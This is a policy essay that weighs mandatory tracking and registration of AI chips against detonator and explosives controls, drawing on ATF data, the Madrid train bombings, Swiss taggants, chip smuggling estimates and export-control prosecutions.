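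Supporters think tracking could increase exports. CAIS Action Fund argues that if Washington can't tell which buyers resell their chips, it will restrict whole countries. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* calls the alternative "trusted trade". The November 2026 export rule strengthens this argument, since honest buyers in Malaysia and Singapore now face licensing because other companies smuggled chips. But the Act doesn't promise faster licences, and if Commerce adds the checks without speeding anything up, Flynn's prediction becomes much more plausible.

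### Who sees the records

A list of chip owners would contain secrets valuable to competitors and foreign intelligence services. If a cloud company learned that a rival had just installed 50,000 chips in Norway, it could guess how much computing power the rival planned to sell, and perhaps cut its own prices first.

The Heritage Foundation replies that companies would have to report only possible diversions, and that a timing check can confirm a chip's location without sending any other data. CAIS Action Fund says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. That isn't guaranteed, because Commerce could choose to keep its own record. Companies could reasonably ask Congress to limit who may see that record and how long Commerce may keep it.

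Some critics fear that the government would go on to ask what the chips are doing. Flynn objected that the version of the Act before the House committee in March 2026 raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would check the tasks that chips run. A ping can't reveal what a chip is running. But a government that wanted to know who was training the most capable models would have an obvious reason to ask, so companies are right to treat location and workloads as separate questions.

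Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the Constitution requires American authorities to get a warrant or the company's consent before hiding trackers in chip shipments, as they have reportedly done. It cites *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which the Supreme Court ruled against police who had tracked a suspect's car by GPS without a valid warrant. The Act's checks are easier to defend, because exporters would know about them and accept them as a condition of selling abroad. That justification would not apply to a compulsory register of chips inside the United States, because the chips' owners would not be asking for permission to export anything.

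### A general-purpose computer

Explosives are regulated because nearly everyone agrees that they are dangerous. A detonator can maim the person holding it, even if that person means no harm. Switching on an AI chip does not injure anyone, and any harm it could contribute to depends on what people run on it. Nvidia's blog post lists CT scanners, DNA sequencers, self-driving cars and casino machines among the uses of its GPUs. On this view, a government has no more reason to register an AI chip than any other computer.

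Nvidia has also said that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than sales of "commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks", in a statement quoted by CAIS Action Fund. Nvidia was arguing about exports, but its examples weaken the case against a register, because governments register both jetliners and pickup trucks. In the United States, the owner of a jetliner must register it with the Federal Aviation Administration, whose public records link the aircraft's serial number to the owner's name, and people generally do not take this as a sign that the airline is under suspicion.

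Opponents can answer that aircraft and trucks also kill people directly when they crash, so their registers have a safety purpose that a chip registry would lack. Registering an aircraft also doesn't require the government to decide whether the buyer is fit to own it. The comparison therefore supports a list of chip owners but not an explosives-style licence, under which the government decides who may have the goods.

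The objection also depends on which chips the rules cover. CSIS reported that the draft Act excluded consumer hardware, but PC Gamer pointed out that the bill defined its scope by export classification numbers, which had included Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, since 2023. Requiring gamers to account for their graphics cards would be very hard to defend, while a rule limited to data-centre chips would affect far fewer people.

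The argument that chips are too ordinary to track is weaker for exported data-centre chips, because the United States already requires a licence for many of them. A location check only tests whether the exporter's description of the sale is still true, so anyone who objects to it on these grounds should oppose the licence too. The argument is much stronger against a domestic register, because American owners can currently buy the same chips without telling the government anything.

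### Which objections also apply to detonators

Explosives firms have made similar complaints, for example about ATF's delivery checks and Europe's deadlines. Hoefer's point about the burden on honest chip companies also applies to explosives, since a quarry has to fill in its logs and a thief doesn't. Governments relaxed some details and dates but kept the main record-keeping rules. Congress could respond to chip companies' complaints about cost in the same way.

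Confidentiality was already a problem in tracking explosives. Thieves could use a list of storage magazines to find explosives, much as rivals could use a list of data centres to find computing power. American and European explosives firms keep most records themselves, so a hacker who broke into one firm's computers would not get the other firms' records. Chip sellers could also keep their own records, if officials can manage without a central count of chips.

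The security objection to chip tracking mostly does not apply to detonators. A flaw in a chip's location software might give an attacker a way into the data centre, but hacking a quarry's stock records does not change how its detonators work. China's electronic detonators carry a more similar risk, since a fault in the authorisation system could stop a blast.

Mandatory chip tracking would also face foreign distrust, a problem that detonator tracking does not have. A French quarry keeps its detonator records for French authorities, under rules that France helped to make, whereas a Malaysian data centre would be proving its chips' location to comply with a US law over which Malaysian voters have no say.

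## Whether records keep detonators out of the wrong hands

Detonator rules are a good model for tracking AI chips only if the rules work. American firms report few thefts of explosives, and bombers in the United States rarely use the kinds that mines and quarries buy. Effective controls could explain both facts, but so could other factors. In one well-documented failure, the explosives used in the 2004 Madrid train bombings came from a mine that had bought them legally and kept records of them.

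### What American firms report missing

Federal explosives licensees reported six thefts in 2025, according to ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report*. There were also 114 reported losses, 15% fewer than the year before. There are just over 9,300 licensees and permittees, so this is about one theft for every 1,550 firms and one loss for every 80.

It is hard to tell from these figures how many detonators went missing. ATF counts incidents, so losing one detonator adds as much to the total as losing a thousand at once. The counts also cover all explosives, and thieves took fireworks and similar products more often than anything else. Commercial explosives made up 87% of the losses, but ATF does not give a separate figure for detonators.

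Firms usually blamed a loss on poor paperwork or on a misfire, in which a charge fails to explode and the crew cannot retrieve it. Of the 120 thefts and losses, 12 ended in full recovery and one in partial recovery. The low recovery rate does not mean that thieves have everything still missing, because nobody is likely to recover a charge buried under broken rock.

The paperwork explanation is more worrying because a dishonest employee would want a theft to look like a paperwork error, although most of these cases are probably honest mistakes.

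The number of thefts also varies a lot from year to year. ATF's *2024 Explosives Incident Report* counted 21, more than three times as many as in 2025, though the United States did not start numbering detonators between those years.

### What bombers use

ATF also records the main charge in explosions, including accidental ones. The table groups its categories.

| Main charge | 2025 | 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
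| Fireworks and other pyrotechnics | 74 | 362 |
| Homemade explosives | 14 | 86 |
| Flammable gases, liquids and solids | 17 | 66 |
| Commercial propellants and ammunition | 11 | 52 |
| Two-part (binary) explosives | 5 | 27 |
| Dynamite, blasting agents, detonating cord, and cast or liquid explosives | 1 | 11 |
| Other | 6 | 57 |
| Unknown or not applicable | 67 | 415 |
| Total | 195 | 1,076 |

Investigators could not classify a large share of the charges. If every unknown charge in 2025 had been dynamite or a similar blasting product, these products would have accounted for 35% of the total instead of less than 1%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on the unclassified charges.

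The table also has no line for detonators, because a detonator only sets off the main charge. If someone used a stolen detonator in a homemade bomb, ATF would list the bomb under homemade explosives. The figures therefore cannot show how often criminals use detonators.

Even if bombers do use few blasting products, the reason is unclear. Licensing may stop them from getting dynamite, and some may then give up. Others may switch to fireworks or homemade mixtures, in which case the controls keep dynamite from them but do not prevent the bombing. Some may never have looked for dynamite, since fireworks are easier to buy.

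The timing suggests that federal licensing deserves only part of the credit. The Institute of Makers of Explosives' position paper *Taggants In Explosives* put the share of American bombings involving commercial explosives at under 2% in November 2001, a year before Congress passed the Safe Explosives Act. A few years earlier, the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) had called federal controls on buying explosives relatively lax and found that many states let people buy them without a background check. In ATF's table for 2021–25, blasting products also made up just under 2% of identified main charges. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because ATF's table includes accidents and the Institute may have defined commercial explosives differently, but they give no sign that the Act caused a large fall.

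The controls could still matter more than such a small share suggests. The National Research Council cited FBI data showing that explosives sensitive enough for a detonator to set off directly, such as dynamite, were used in a larger share of the bombings that killed or injured people. Keeping dynamite from a few determined bombers might therefore save more lives than stopping many vandals who use fireworks.

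Some dynamite leaves lawful possession. American authorities recorded dynamite as the main charge in 460 recoveries and two explosions from 2021 to 2025. Recoveries include explosives that people hand in, so many of the 460 recoveries may have involved no criminal plan.

### The mine behind the Madrid bombings

On 11 March 2004, ten bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people and injured 1,857, according to the trial court's judgment, the *Sentencia* (2007). The court found that all or much of the dynamite came from the Conchita mine in Asturias, in northern Spain. A former miner had agreed to supply the bombers. Couriers took the first loads to Madrid by bus, and on the night of 28 February three of the bombers went to the mine themselves and filled rucksacks and sports bags.

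The mine had a book for recording its explosives, but the overseer wrote down whatever quantity the miners said they had used, without checking. Miners took dynamite straight from 25-kilogram boxes around the mine entrances. They also had the keys to the small magazines that held the detonators, and at the end of the day they hid them by a rock or behind a tree.

This made theft easy. The thieves, helped by at least one miner, left the surplus dynamite at an agreed spot on the hillside for someone to collect, while the book listed it as used. The court did not find that the overseer had taken an active part. Barrenechea, a lawyer who covered the trial for openDemocracy, reported that witnesses confirmed the lax security.

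According to the court, the Guardia Civil, the police force that supervised the mine's explosives, checked only that the book matched deliveries from the supplier. A witness at a parliamentary inquiry by Spain's Congreso (2004) described a somewhat stricter system, in which officers compared the books with delivery papers every month and visited during the year to inspect the locks and count the explosives and detonators in the magazines.

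Even under the stricter system, a mine could hide a theft by recording the stolen dynamite as used. An officer's count of the stock would then match the balance in the book. A dishonest American blaster could do the same.

Sometimes the police did find a discrepancy. The overseer or the mine's engineer would then call it a clerical error, and the police would drop the matter. The overseer used this excuse for a 50-kilogram gap in the entry for 1 March 2004, ten days before the bombings.

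The police also had a warning that did not depend on records. In early 2003 an informer told Guardia Civil officers that a man had 150 kilograms of explosives for sale, and that the man's supplier was a brother-in-law who had worked at the mine. The officers considered the tip reliable and asked for a sample. After consulting a colleague who knew about explosives, they destroyed the sample without analysing its composition.

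### What investigators could trace

On 3 April 2004, seven suspects blew themselves up in a flat in Leganés, near Madrid, as police surrounded them. In the ruins, investigators found 594 dynamite wrappers, 379 of which had a printed lot number. Thirty-seven came from lot 033N212, the same lot as the missing 50 kilograms. The lot number therefore let investigators connect the flat with a specific gap in the mine's records, even though those records were badly kept, but only after the attack.

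The investigators also found 238 detonators and could identify who made them and in what year. Police had already found seven detonators on the day of the bombings, in a van the bombers had left near a station. If each of those seven had carried a European code with its own item number, and sales records had been good, police might have traced them to a particular mine within a day or two.

In the same case, the court could trace a phone card by its individual number. The card was in the phone that served as the timer for a bomb that failed to explode. It had passed from a distributor to a wholesaler, and then to a Madrid shop run by one of the men who planted the bombs. It came from a batch of 30, and the court linked at least nine of the cards in that batch to members of the group.

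The phone itself was harder to identify because the identity number on its sticker differed from the one in its electronics. Someone had changed the casing, deliberately or by accident. A sticker is not reliable proof of identity for a phone or an AI server.

Numbering the detonators would have helped the police after the attack, but probably would not have prevented it. The overseer could have copied the numbers of stolen detonators into the book as easily as he wrote down false quantities of dynamite. To stop the thefts, someone would have had to lock the magazines properly and check what the crew used in each blast.

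### How far Madrid influenced the European rules

Spain quickly changed its own record-keeping rules with an order of 21 July 2004. The order set out what explosives registers had to contain and how firms should keep them, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2015), Spain's official gazette. It covered the movement of explosives and also their use, where the Conchita mine's records had failed.

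The EU directive on item-level codes came almost four years later, in April 2008, and Spain put it into national law in 2009. The timing suggests Madrid may have influenced the directive but does not prove it, and other plots had also kept attention on explosives. In 2006, British police said they had foiled one such plot, to bomb flights to the United States. Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest* reported that year that the EU's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, wanted a conference on explosives to give priority to a Swiss technique for tracing them.

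### The Swiss experiment with taggants

That technique uses taggants, tiny coded particles that manufacturers mix into explosives. Some of the particles survive a blast that might destroy a label. The best-known kind is a plastic particle with coloured layers, whose order forms the code. Investigators can pull these particles out of the debris with a magnet and read them under a microscope. Switzerland has required taggants in many commercial explosives since 1980.

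Swiss investigators found taggants after 63 of 254 bombings from 1984 to 1994. Police solved 44% of those 63 cases, compared with 16% of the others.

The taggants may not have caused the difference. When Swiss investigators found no taggants, they assumed that the bomber had used an untagged explosive, such as gunpowder or a homemade mixture. So the comparison is largely between bombs made with commercial explosives and bombs made with something else. A bomber who steals dynamite may leave other evidence that helps the police, such as a broken lock, a theft report or colleagues who suspect something.

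Each code also covered too much explosive to identify a buyer. Swiss manufacturers first used a different code for each batch but found this too difficult. After two years, they switched to one code for everything a manufacturer made in six months, or for 150 tons of explosive if it reached that amount sooner. According to the National Research Council, retailers did not put the date of manufacture on the sales slips they sent to the police. Swiss investigators still found taggants useful for showing that two bombs came from the same source.

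High-profile bombings in Switzerland stopped after the law took effect, and minor ones, such as attacks on mailboxes, became less common. But the law also required buyers to pass an exam and get a licence, and made everyone lock up their explosives. The number of retailers fell from at least 200 to fewer than 50. Many farmers stopped using explosives themselves because the course cost 900 to 2,500 francs. Bombings also declined in neighbouring countries as the political situation in Europe changed. The Council concluded that there were too many possible causes to identify the main one.

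Switzerland is an even weaker precedent for numbering detonators. Its law mentioned detonators, but nobody had tried putting taggants in them by the time the Council's members visited in 1997.

### Why the United States rejected taggants

Congress had ordered the Council's study in 1996, after the bombings of the World Trade Center and a federal building in Oklahoma City. The Council recommended against requiring taggants at the time, because the likely benefits did not justify the cost. Taggants would have raised the price of expensive dynamite by 6% to 11%. They would have raised the price of the cheap ammonium nitrate mixtures that most American blasters use by 60% to more than 100%, not counting the cost of processing and records.

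The Council wanted Congress to improve licensing and storage first. It recommended extending the federal rules for explosives sold across state lines to sales within a state, and giving ATF the power and money to make sure buyers stored high explosives securely. Congress followed much of the licensing advice four years later, when it passed the Safe Explosives Act. The Council also recommended more research on taggants, so that a better one would be ready if bombings became more serious.

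The American system could already trace some explosives in 1995, when ATF carried out 240 traces using package marks and firms' records. This is good evidence that batch marks are useful, although tracing an explosive to its last lawful owner does not necessarily identify who stole it.

According to the National Research Council, the explosives industry's trade group, the Institute of Makers of Explosives, supported a national licensing programme but opposed taggants. It objected that taggants could be unsafe, harm the environment, contaminate mined products and cost too much for little benefit to the police. Intel worried that taggants would contaminate the quartz used to make semiconductors.

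The safety concern came partly from a 1979 explosion at an Arkansas factory. A lawsuit blamed taggants, but the parties settled, and the Council had too little information to tell whether taggants had been there.

The Swiss solve rates do not show whether taggants worked. By 2001 the Institute was arguing that the Swiss programme had failed to catch or deter bombers, which goes further than the evidence.

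Most of these objections are weak when applied to Europe's detonator codes. A code on a detonator's shell does not change the explosive inside or add coded particles to the rock. The Council discussed tagging detonators but did not study it in depth. Its advice therefore supports putting licensing and storage first, but it is only a weak argument against numbering.

### Whether numbering adds anything to licensing

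Comparing detonator losses in the United States and the EU would not by itself show what the EU's codes achieve. Both license the explosives trade, and only the EU requires a code on nearly every detonator, but they differ in other ways too. European firms have stricter record-keeping duties, and their countries have their own storage rules and their own ways of counting thefts. If researchers found that European firms lost half as many detonators as American ones, the codes would be only one possible reason.

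A comparison of Europe before and after the codes has no control group within the EU, because the directive set the same deadlines for every member state. Thefts can also change sharply by chance. American thefts fell from 21 in 2024 to six in 2025 without any codes. If a European country had seen the same drop just after the codes arrived in April 2013, its government might well have credited the codes.

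Researchers could learn more by studying what happens after police recover a detonator. They could measure how often a trace identifies the last lawful holder, how long the trace takes, and how many possible buyers remain when it ends. Putting a serial number on each detonator should directly affect all three.

EU rules allow the smallest detonators to carry only a country and factory number, while larger ones must carry a full code, so researchers could compare attempts to trace the two kinds under the same licensing rules. They could also study the effect of record-keeping. Firms had to start recording the codes in April 2015, two years after manufacturers had to start marking detonators, so comparing detonators sold before and after April 2015 would suggest how much of the benefit comes from the records.

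Neither comparison would show whether codes deter theft. The Council thought it reasonable to suppose that taggants would deter some bombers, but knew of no evidence that they did.

It would be very difficult to run a controlled trial of whether serial numbers deter theft, because thefts are rare. If ATF chose half of American firms at random and supplied them only with numbered detonators, it could expect about three thefts a year in each half at the 2025 rate, and some of those would involve fireworks. Even if numbering prevented half of all thefts, it could take many years to distinguish its effect from chance.

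A trial would be much more practical for chips. Smugglers may have taken hundreds of thousands of them into China, so there should be far more cases to detect. Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could randomly assign similar foreign data centres to either pings or scheduled audits. Inspectors could then visit both groups without notice, count the chips and check their keys to see which method had missed more cases.

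## Whether many lawful buyers defeat a licensing system

Detonators have thousands of licensed buyers, which suggests that governments could also license the many scattered lawful buyers who get most AI chips. Even if all 9,309 licensees and permittees in ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) bought detonators, the average firm would buy more than 4,000 a year.

ATF licenses and inspects the many firms that lawfully buy detonators, so the number of buyers is a weak objection to licensing on its own. Chips are harder to control because many chip buyers need no licence, can resell more freely and operate outside the United States.

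### Purchase, resale and jurisdiction

An American quarry needs a permit before it can receive detonators, but an American company needs no similar permit to buy AI chips for domestic use. Until November 2026, many foreign companies could also buy them without a licence. Since then, exporters have needed a licence for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, unless the buyer is headquartered in America. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that exemption applies only if companies meet certain reporting requirements. The rule also requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

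Sales inside the United States remain a gap. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in America had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Some of those deals may have been legal, but several of the smuggling cases below also involve companies based in America, so officials may need information about some domestic sales to enforce export rules.

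A quarry with surplus detonators can pass them on only to someone else with a licence or permit. Chip resales are starting to face similar limits. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule covers sales within the five countries as well as exports to them. A Malaysian data centre may therefore need an American licence to sell its chips to a buyer in Malaysia.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that the licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China restrict resale and require the companies involved to document who will use the chips. These conditions are about as strict as those in explosives law, but American officials would find it very difficult to check compliance inside China. They could more easily record every serial number before the chips reach China, because the chips must first pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government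 can collect a 25% tariff.

ATF can visit any licensee and order a stock count. The Commerce Department has less power over a data centre in Malaysia, so it is also pressing governments to act. It has warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule could face import restrictions or tougher licensing. This may persuade some governments to investigate, but it is much slower than sending an inspector.

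Foreign authorities sometimes act themselves. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A registry could therefore cover more than two-thirds of the total by collecting reports from these five companies.

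Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its estimates imply that the world had roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. A registry of the five largest owners would cover about 15.6 million and miss about 6.4 million. Epoch's *AI Chip Owners* cannot fully break down the remainder, which includes chips owned by smaller cloud companies, Chinese companies and AI developers such as xAI.

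The five-company registry would be fairly useful for finding out who could train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. All of these except CoreWeave are in the registry, so officials could ask those four about their biggest customers.

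The same registry would be nearly useless against smuggling. None of the five is the suspected buyer in the cases below. Smugglers also mainly want Nvidia chips. Ownership of these is less concentrated, because Google and Amazon get much of their computing power from chips they design themselves. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for only about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a registry of only the largest buyers would miss about half of those sales by value.

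A better design might cover everyone who owns more than a certain amount of computing power. The November rule already uses a threshold of roughly 760 H100s for data centres that serve Chinese companies. A registry with the same threshold would have included at most about 8,400 owners outside the big five at the end of 2025 (6.4 million divided by 760), which is fewer than the number of explosives firms on ATF's list.

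The true number would have been much lower, since many of these owners have far more than 760. The maximum rises as companies buy more chips. It would be about 25,000 by now if capacity kept doubling every seven months. The government could keep the maximum steady by raising the threshold as the world total grew.

A smuggler could stay below the threshold by buying through several small companies. Tang and Tran describe a similar problem in cloud computing, where a customer might split one large job among ten clusters. Members of their working group thought the threshold might then have to be one-tenth as high. For a chip registry, that would mean a threshold of 76 H100-equivalents and up to 84,000 owners at the end of 2025, about nine times as many as the ATF licenses.

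### How many chips smugglers take

Chips are often sold several times before they reach the final user, and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. In a typical case, a company that looks legitimate buys the chips and names a false user, and intermediaries then send the chips to China through another country.

The estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025 probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch's central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% confidence range of 211,000 to 1.086 million. That many chips would provide as much computing power as about 660,000 H100s, or roughly 3% of the world's total and a third of China's.

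Epoch estimated the number in two ways:

- **Diversion:** It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling.
- **Resale:** It estimated how many dealers in China sell smuggled chips and how many each one sells.

It then combined the results, giving more weight to the first. The known allegations cover about 157,000 chips, and more than 80% of those come from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. If either allegation is badly wrong, the estimate could change a lot.

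The biggest uncertainty is how much chip smuggling goes undetected. Epoch's central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it. The true total would be ten times what they have found if they have found only 10%, but only a quarter larger if they have found 80%.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate a two-year total of 378,000. Epoch borrowed parts of CNAS's method for its resale estimate, so a mistake by CNAS could affect all three estimates.

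CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers have a reason to exaggerate how many chips they can supply.

Nvidia's description of the known diversion as "insignificant" is hard to accept. Epoch found that the chips in public allegations of diversion alone would provide about a quarter as much computing power as China had bought legally or made itself. Some of those allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but the remainder would still have to be very small to justify Nvidia's description.

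Trade records show much less. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts.

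These totals are far smaller than Epoch's estimate, but they are weak evidence against it because Kondi counted only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned and searched six months of Chinese government records. Kondi concluded that the findings almost certainly understated the problem.

### The Super Micro case

The largest American prosecution for diverting AI chips began in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege the defendants arranged the purchases and helped prepare false documents naming the company as the user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

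The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the company bought, and prosecutors have not said that all of it reached China. They specify at least $510 million of servers that went there between late April and mid-May 2025. But the indictment, as quoted by Epoch, alleges that the company could not store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China.

One of the three defendants, the broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

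### Would explosives rules have caught the smugglers?

Smaller American cases also show that a licensing system would have to detect buyers with little evidence of a real business or assets. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes Janford Realtor, a Florida company that allegedly exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors said the company had never completed a property deal. In Texas, Hao Global exported or tried to export $160 million of chips under false descriptions, although a federal prosecutor said it had virtually no assets.

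The third company, Earthmade Computer, was a California technology business. Its owner allegedly smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China by using false paperwork and shipping them through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

The table gives a rough judgement of whether four explosives rules would have exposed each scheme if they had applied to chips. Several of the allegations remain unproven.

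| Case | Buyer licensing | Delivery to named people | Stock counts | Loss reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, but late | Unlikely |
| Hao Global | Likely | Unlikely | Likely, but late | Unlikely |
| Earthmade | Possibly | Possibly | Likely, but late | Unlikely |
| Super Micro's customer | Possibly | Unlikely | Only if inspectors tested the servers | Unlikely |
| Megaspeed | Possibly | Unlikely | Likely | Possibly |
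| Chinese universities | No | No | No | No |

Buyer licensing looks most useful against Janford and Hao Global. However, criminal record checks like ATF's might have missed both, because a shell company can have directors with clean records. To catch them, an official would have had to ask where the company planned to run its chips and whether the building had enough power. A property company with no data centre would have struggled to answer.

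Explosives law also suggests a way to limit purchases. A quarry can buy only as many detonators as it can lawfully store. If a similar limit had applied to Super Micro's customer, officials might have questioned its orders long before they reached $2.5 billion. A buyer could lie about its capacity, but a data centre and its power supply are harder to fake than a letter.

The rule on delivery to named people would have achieved little. It protects an honest quarry from an impostor who comes to collect its detonators. In most of these cases, the buyer's own staff allegedly took part, and they could have put their own names on the list. The rule might have helped with Earthmade if someone had checked who received the servers at the declared destination.

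Loss reports have the same weakness, since a company that secretly sends its chips to China will not report them missing. A requirement to report losses might still have helped with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap may have an innocent explanation. But if Megaspeed had been required to report losses and had not done so, officials could have demanded that explanation without first proving that any chips were in China.

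The Megaspeed gap also shows that a stock count can be useful. Super Micro's own count was less successful. Its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at its customer's warehouses in August 2025, EconoTimes reports, but prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working replicas. A test of each server's cryptographic key would have exposed the replicas. But by the time of the count, servers worth at least $510 million had allegedly been in China for about three months.

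None of the four rules would have applied to the Chinese universities, because they bought their chips inside China. Epoch says it is not illegal there to sell chips restricted by American export rules. An American explosives rule, applied to chips, could have worked only before the chips left the last country willing to enforce it.

Explosives rules rely on most licensees wanting to keep their licences. A quarry that sold detonators to criminals could lose its whole business over items worth only a few dollars each. Smuggled AI chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times their normal price, according to Epoch, so a $43,000 chip could bring in an extra $21,500 to $43,000. A shell company set up to smuggle chips has no other business to lose, so refusing it a licence would do much more to prevent smuggling than threatening to cancel one.

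### Who would inspect the buyers

Public figures do not allow a direct comparison of inspection staff. ATF's fact sheet describes regular inspections but gives no number of inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security "extremely constrained", which is too vague to show how many inspectors it has.

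ATF has a list of every licensee, knows where they store their explosives and can visit them under American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security often has to learn from trade data or a tip that a buyer deserves attention, then send someone abroad and secure another government's cooperation. So a Bureau inspector would probably complete fewer visits a year than an ATF inspector.

The Super Micro case suggests how late an inspection can come. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department inspected in December 2025, about seven months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China. Prosecutors say the defendants showed the inspectors some of the same replicas they had shown Super Micro's auditors in August. With more inspectors, the department might have inspected sooner, but the inspectors would also have needed equipment to test what they found.

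If one inspector could visit 50 sites a year, at a total cost of $200,000 including travel, inspecting 8,400 owners once a year, with one site each, would take 168 inspectors and cost about $34 million a year. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government $12 million over six years. If all of that went to inspectors, it would pay for ten over the six years, enough for 500 visits a year.

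The Bureau would therefore have to choose its targets. It could start with foreign companies that buy more chips than their data centres can hold, and those whose chips have stopped responding to location checks. Tang and Tran's working group saw location checks mainly as a way to narrow the search, because there are too many chips for regulators to monitor. However, as of February 2026, Nvidia's own location software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. The older H100s and H200s, which feature in several of the smuggling cases, would still need visits or another kind of check.

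## How the hazard itself differs

With so few inspectors, the Bureau would have to leave many small losses uninvestigated. ATF cannot safely do that with detonators, because one is enough for a bomb. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips working together, so a few missing chips matter much less. Chips also last for years, people can use them from another country, and their substitutes differ from those for detonators.

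### How many have to go missing

Let N be the number of units sold, p the share that goes missing, and T the number someone needs to do serious harm. If pN, the number missing, is smaller than T, even someone who collected every missing unit would not have enough.

For detonators, T is 1. US sales totaled 39.2 million in 2018. ATF does not publish how many go missing, but it recorded 120 thefts and losses of explosives in 2025. If each had involved one detonator, p would be about three in a million. The true figure could be lower, because many incidents involved other explosives, or higher, because one incident can cover a whole box. To keep pN below T, firms would have to lose fewer than one detonator in 39 million, which no record-keeping system is likely to achieve.

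For chips, T depends on the model. The AI Diffusion Rule singled out models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If it averages 40% of that over a 100-day training run (8.64 million seconds), then:

- operations per chip = 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.46 × 10^21
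- T = 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the world's chips and for smuggling in 2024 and 2025, both in H100-equivalents.

| | Detonators (United States) | AI chips (worldwide) |
|---|---|---|
| N | 39.2 million a year | 22 million in existence |
| p | 0.0003%, if each incident involved one detonator | 3% |
| pN | 120 | 660,000 |
| T | 1 | 29,000 |
| pN ÷ T | 120 | 23 |

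The loss rate for chips is about 10,000 times as high, but the missing chips could support only 23 of these training runs at a time. A government that wants to prevent even one such run would still consider that far too many.

The figure of 23 also depends on the smuggled chips ending up in large groups. Chips scattered among many buyers are much less useful for training. For example, the 56 restricted chips that Kondi found in Chinese universities' purchases cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the $13.4 million of shipments Kondi traced through Southeast Asia and India would contain about 440 more. Even in one building, all 500 or so chips would need about 16 years to do 10^26 operations.

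A single large buyer, however, might obtain enough chips for the 100-day run. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports cited by Kondi. Nvidia found about 50,000 fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than the company had imported, and the difference is unexplained. If those missing chips are at least as fast as H100s and went to one customer, that customer would have more than enough.

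Scattered chip losses are tolerable if the concern is training, but less so if the concern is someone running a dangerous model that already exists, because that takes far fewer chips, sometimes a single server. A chip registry would then need to be almost as precise as a detonator log, which is probably not achievable.

For training, a registry could require owners to report a loss of 72 or more chips, about one Blackwell rack, within 24 hours and to list smaller losses once a year. The count should run over 12 months, or a dishonest owner could lose ten chips every week and never have to report promptly. To collect 29,000 chips without triggering a prompt report, a smuggler would then need more than 400 owners to each lose just under a rack. If the limit were 760 chips, about 40 owners would be enough.

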